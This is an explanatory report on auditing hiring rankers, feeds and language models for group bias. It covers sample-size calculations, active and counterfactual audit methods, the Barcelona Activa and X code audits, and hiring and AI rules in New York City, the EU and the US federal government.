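$$\frac{3\times1^2+2\times2^2+1\times3^2}{6}=\frac{10}{3}$$

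With *N* independent rankings, the standard error of the mean rank difference is $\sqrt{(10/3)/N}$. The detection floor is 2.8 standard errors, for an 80% chance of finding a real gap with a test at the 5% level. To detect a gap of 0.067 positions, the size of the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants, an auditor needs

$$N=\frac{2.8^2\times10/3}{0.067^2}\approx5{,}800$$

rankings. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many, about 23,000. If each ranking contains two men and two women and the auditor compares the averages for each gender, the variance falls to 5/3 and the number needed to about 2,900. Testing many groups and decisions at once has the opposite effect. With the strictest correction for 36 tests, the original 5,800 rises to about 12,000.

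Accounting for qualifications can lower these numbers. In a disguised audit, most of the variation in rank may come from the applications themselves, since a strong one usually ranks high whatever name is on it. The auditor can estimate the rank expected at each quality level and measure how far each group departs from it. If qualifications explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in rank differences, the number of rankings needed becomes

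$$N_{\text{adjusted}}=(1-R^2)\,N$$

With $R^2=0.8$, about 1,160 rankings would be enough to detect the same gap.

However, very large differences in applicants' quality can hide the bias the audit is meant to detect. A slight preference for a group changes the order only of applicants who are close in quality, so large differences would shrink the gap between groups along with the noise.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's extended hiring audit, five models each ranked 750 sets of four applications. With 750 random rankings of equal applicants, the floor would be about 0.19 positions. Adjusting for quality and combining the five models' answers helped lower it to 0.074. But five rankings of the same four applications are less informative than five rankings of different ones, so an auditor with a limited budget should usually pay for new applications rather than repeats.

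### What outsiders can test

An outside auditor may have to pay for each request to a model, and companies often limit how many they accept. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use fewer requests by choosing the most informative ones.

The method estimates how much a model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks, differs between groups. In a candidate search, the auditor would compare the AUC for women with the AUC for men. The AUC for women is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen qualified woman higher than a randomly chosen unqualified woman.

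The auditor first submits a small sample of texts, then trains two small stand-in models that both approximately reproduce the scores received so far. One is trained to make the AUC gap as large as those scores allow, and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between their two gaps. The auditor then submits the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

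Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. The table shows how many requests each method needed before its average error fell below a chosen limit:

| Audited model | Error limit | Active method | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
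| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. The test of GPT-4.1 mini, which inferred occupations from short biographies, is closer to a real audit. The saving was smaller there, and the true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The method also requires a score, a correct answer and a group label for each text, and training the stand-ins takes considerable computing power.

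In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the test résumés instead. The model first writes résumés with no personal details, some of which fit the job and some of which don't, then adds details that suggest characteristics such as gender, age or disability. The unsuitable candidates are a useful control because an audit of qualified applicants alone could miss a system that unfairly promotes unqualified members of one group.

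The researchers, most of whom work for a staffing company in India, tried this on an example ranker with five jobs and 100 candidates. Of 90 checks, 86 passed and four needed investigation. One of the four concerned the original résumés, so it reflected the quality of the ranking rather than bias.

The method behind these results can miss bias against a whole group because it ranks each version of the résumés separately. If the model took ten points from every woman's score, the women's résumés would stay in the same order, and none of the rank measures would change. The "impact ratio" has the same problem. It measures how many of the ten shortlisted candidates remain when all the résumés change to another version. Ten candidates make the shortlist either way, so a group can't lose places to another group, and passing this test doesn't show that the model meets the four-fifths rule.

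Hartmann and colleagues' measure would also miss a uniform penalty, because it compares women only with women and men only with men. The résumé method would reveal one, because it records changes in score. To see how far the penalty lowers an applicant's rank, an auditor could put one altered résumé into a list of unaltered ones.

The résumé test also needs a control for rewording. Candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, but some of this movement may have come from small wording changes unrelated to the group. Rewriting the résumés without adding any personal details would show how much.

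### A deployed talent search

Tests with invented applications can isolate a model's response to a cue, but they don't show what happens to real applicants. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. Agency staff choose filters and keywords, the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles, and staff shortlist candidates for the employer. TalentClue is not known to use a language model.

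The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even for full-time jobs, where 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.758. The ratio was 1.03 for part-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Galdón-Clavell notes that data cleaning could explain their absence.

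The audit can't show what caused these gaps. It had no data on qualifications, and TalentClue did not disclose its matching logic even to Barcelona Activa. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded how often they did. A paired audit of TalentClue could measure the platform's contribution, though it would miss the effect of the staff's choices. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends looking for gaps at each stage: which candidates appear, where they rank, how often people override the system, and who is selected.

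Such audits also depend on knowing who belongs to which group. In Barcelona, 24% of records were missing gender. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, who may not be typical of the rest. Even a willing company may therefore be unable to audit its own outcomes reliably.

### Political neutrality in feeds

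X has published much of the code behind its feed, including parts that use its language model, Grok. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the posts users see and traced each decision back through the code. They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, label list or setting that X has not released.

Grok labels posts as politically left, right or neutral when X turns on the relevant part of the system. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter or ranking rule that uses it. However, the system can record how many posts with each label it shows to each user.

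This supports the claim that X's ranker ignores the political label, but not the claim that the feed favors no side. The published code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, and the real values are stored elsewhere. The models that predict engagement are missing too, and they could favor one side's posts without using the label.

X's 2023 ranking code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 code that runs the feed has no such rule, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model. The boost may be gone, or the model may have learned a similar preference. The release also contains some 2023 code that the current feed doesn't run, so an auditor who searched for the old rule could mistake it for a current one.

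Researchers can measure what a feed shows by creating sock puppets, which are accounts that imitate users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a study by Duskin and colleagues that found a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors on Twitter. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 sock puppets to test whether TikTok ranks comments differently for users with different politics. The researchers trained the accounts on left- or right-leaning material from sources of similar popularity, then checked whether the recommended videos matched the intended leaning.

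Auditors need a baseline to judge whether a ranking model skews a feed, because one side may simply post more. They could get one by showing the same posts in chronological order. Even with that baseline, a sock-puppet audit can't identify what causes a skew, so it works best combined with a code audit, which can't measure the code's effect on the feed by itself.

Outside audits of code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code directly. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it doesn't exclude such requests. To test X's neutrality, researchers would need the real ranking weights, Grok's prompts and label definitions, and observations of the running system.

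### New York City's hiring-audit law

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers to get a bias audit before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion, and to notify candidates (Crowell & Moring, *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, 2022). The audits are annual. Mobley and Flanagan (*New York City set to enforce AI law*, 2023) give 5 July 2023 as the planned start of enforcement, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe the law as still in effect in August 2026.

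Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. The State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

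Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published an audit. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with poor results may have been less likely to publish, so this figure doesn't show that 96% of the tools in use would pass.

An audit based on shortlisting ratios could flag the model that ranked Mary and Ruth below Tom and Paul, even though that model ignored gender. The audit could miss gaps that appear only in some kinds of jobs, as in Barcelona, and it could miss small gaps. If 10% of men and 8.5% of women are shortlisted, the ratio is 0.85, which is above the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8. But for every 10,000 women who apply, 150 fewer are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate.

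### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring once they are in use. These duties do not apply yet. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package of changes agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027.

Continuous monitoring could catch a gap that appears after an update, which an annual audit might miss for months. But the EU AI Act makes the system's provider responsible for the monitoring plan, while employers hold much of the evidence about who reaches a shortlist. A provider that sees only its own model's scores would miss gaps created by an employer's filters. EU law also has no numerical benchmark like the four-fifths rule, so two providers could measure the same gap and disagree about whether it matters.

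### US rules on "unbiased AI"

The US federal rules apply to language models that government agencies buy, not to private employers' hiring tools or to social media feeds. They rest on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that, under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless a user asks for them.

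*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires two years after its December 2025 release unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

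The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, was still revising its draft contract terms in August. That month, EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy groups urged it to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, arguing that they were poorly defined.

Staff reports could catch an openly partisan answer but probably not a slant in rankings, because an employee using a model to sort grant applications would not notice that one group ranks 0.067 positions lower on average. The focus on intent is another limitation, since a model can learn to favor one side from its training data without anyone planning it.
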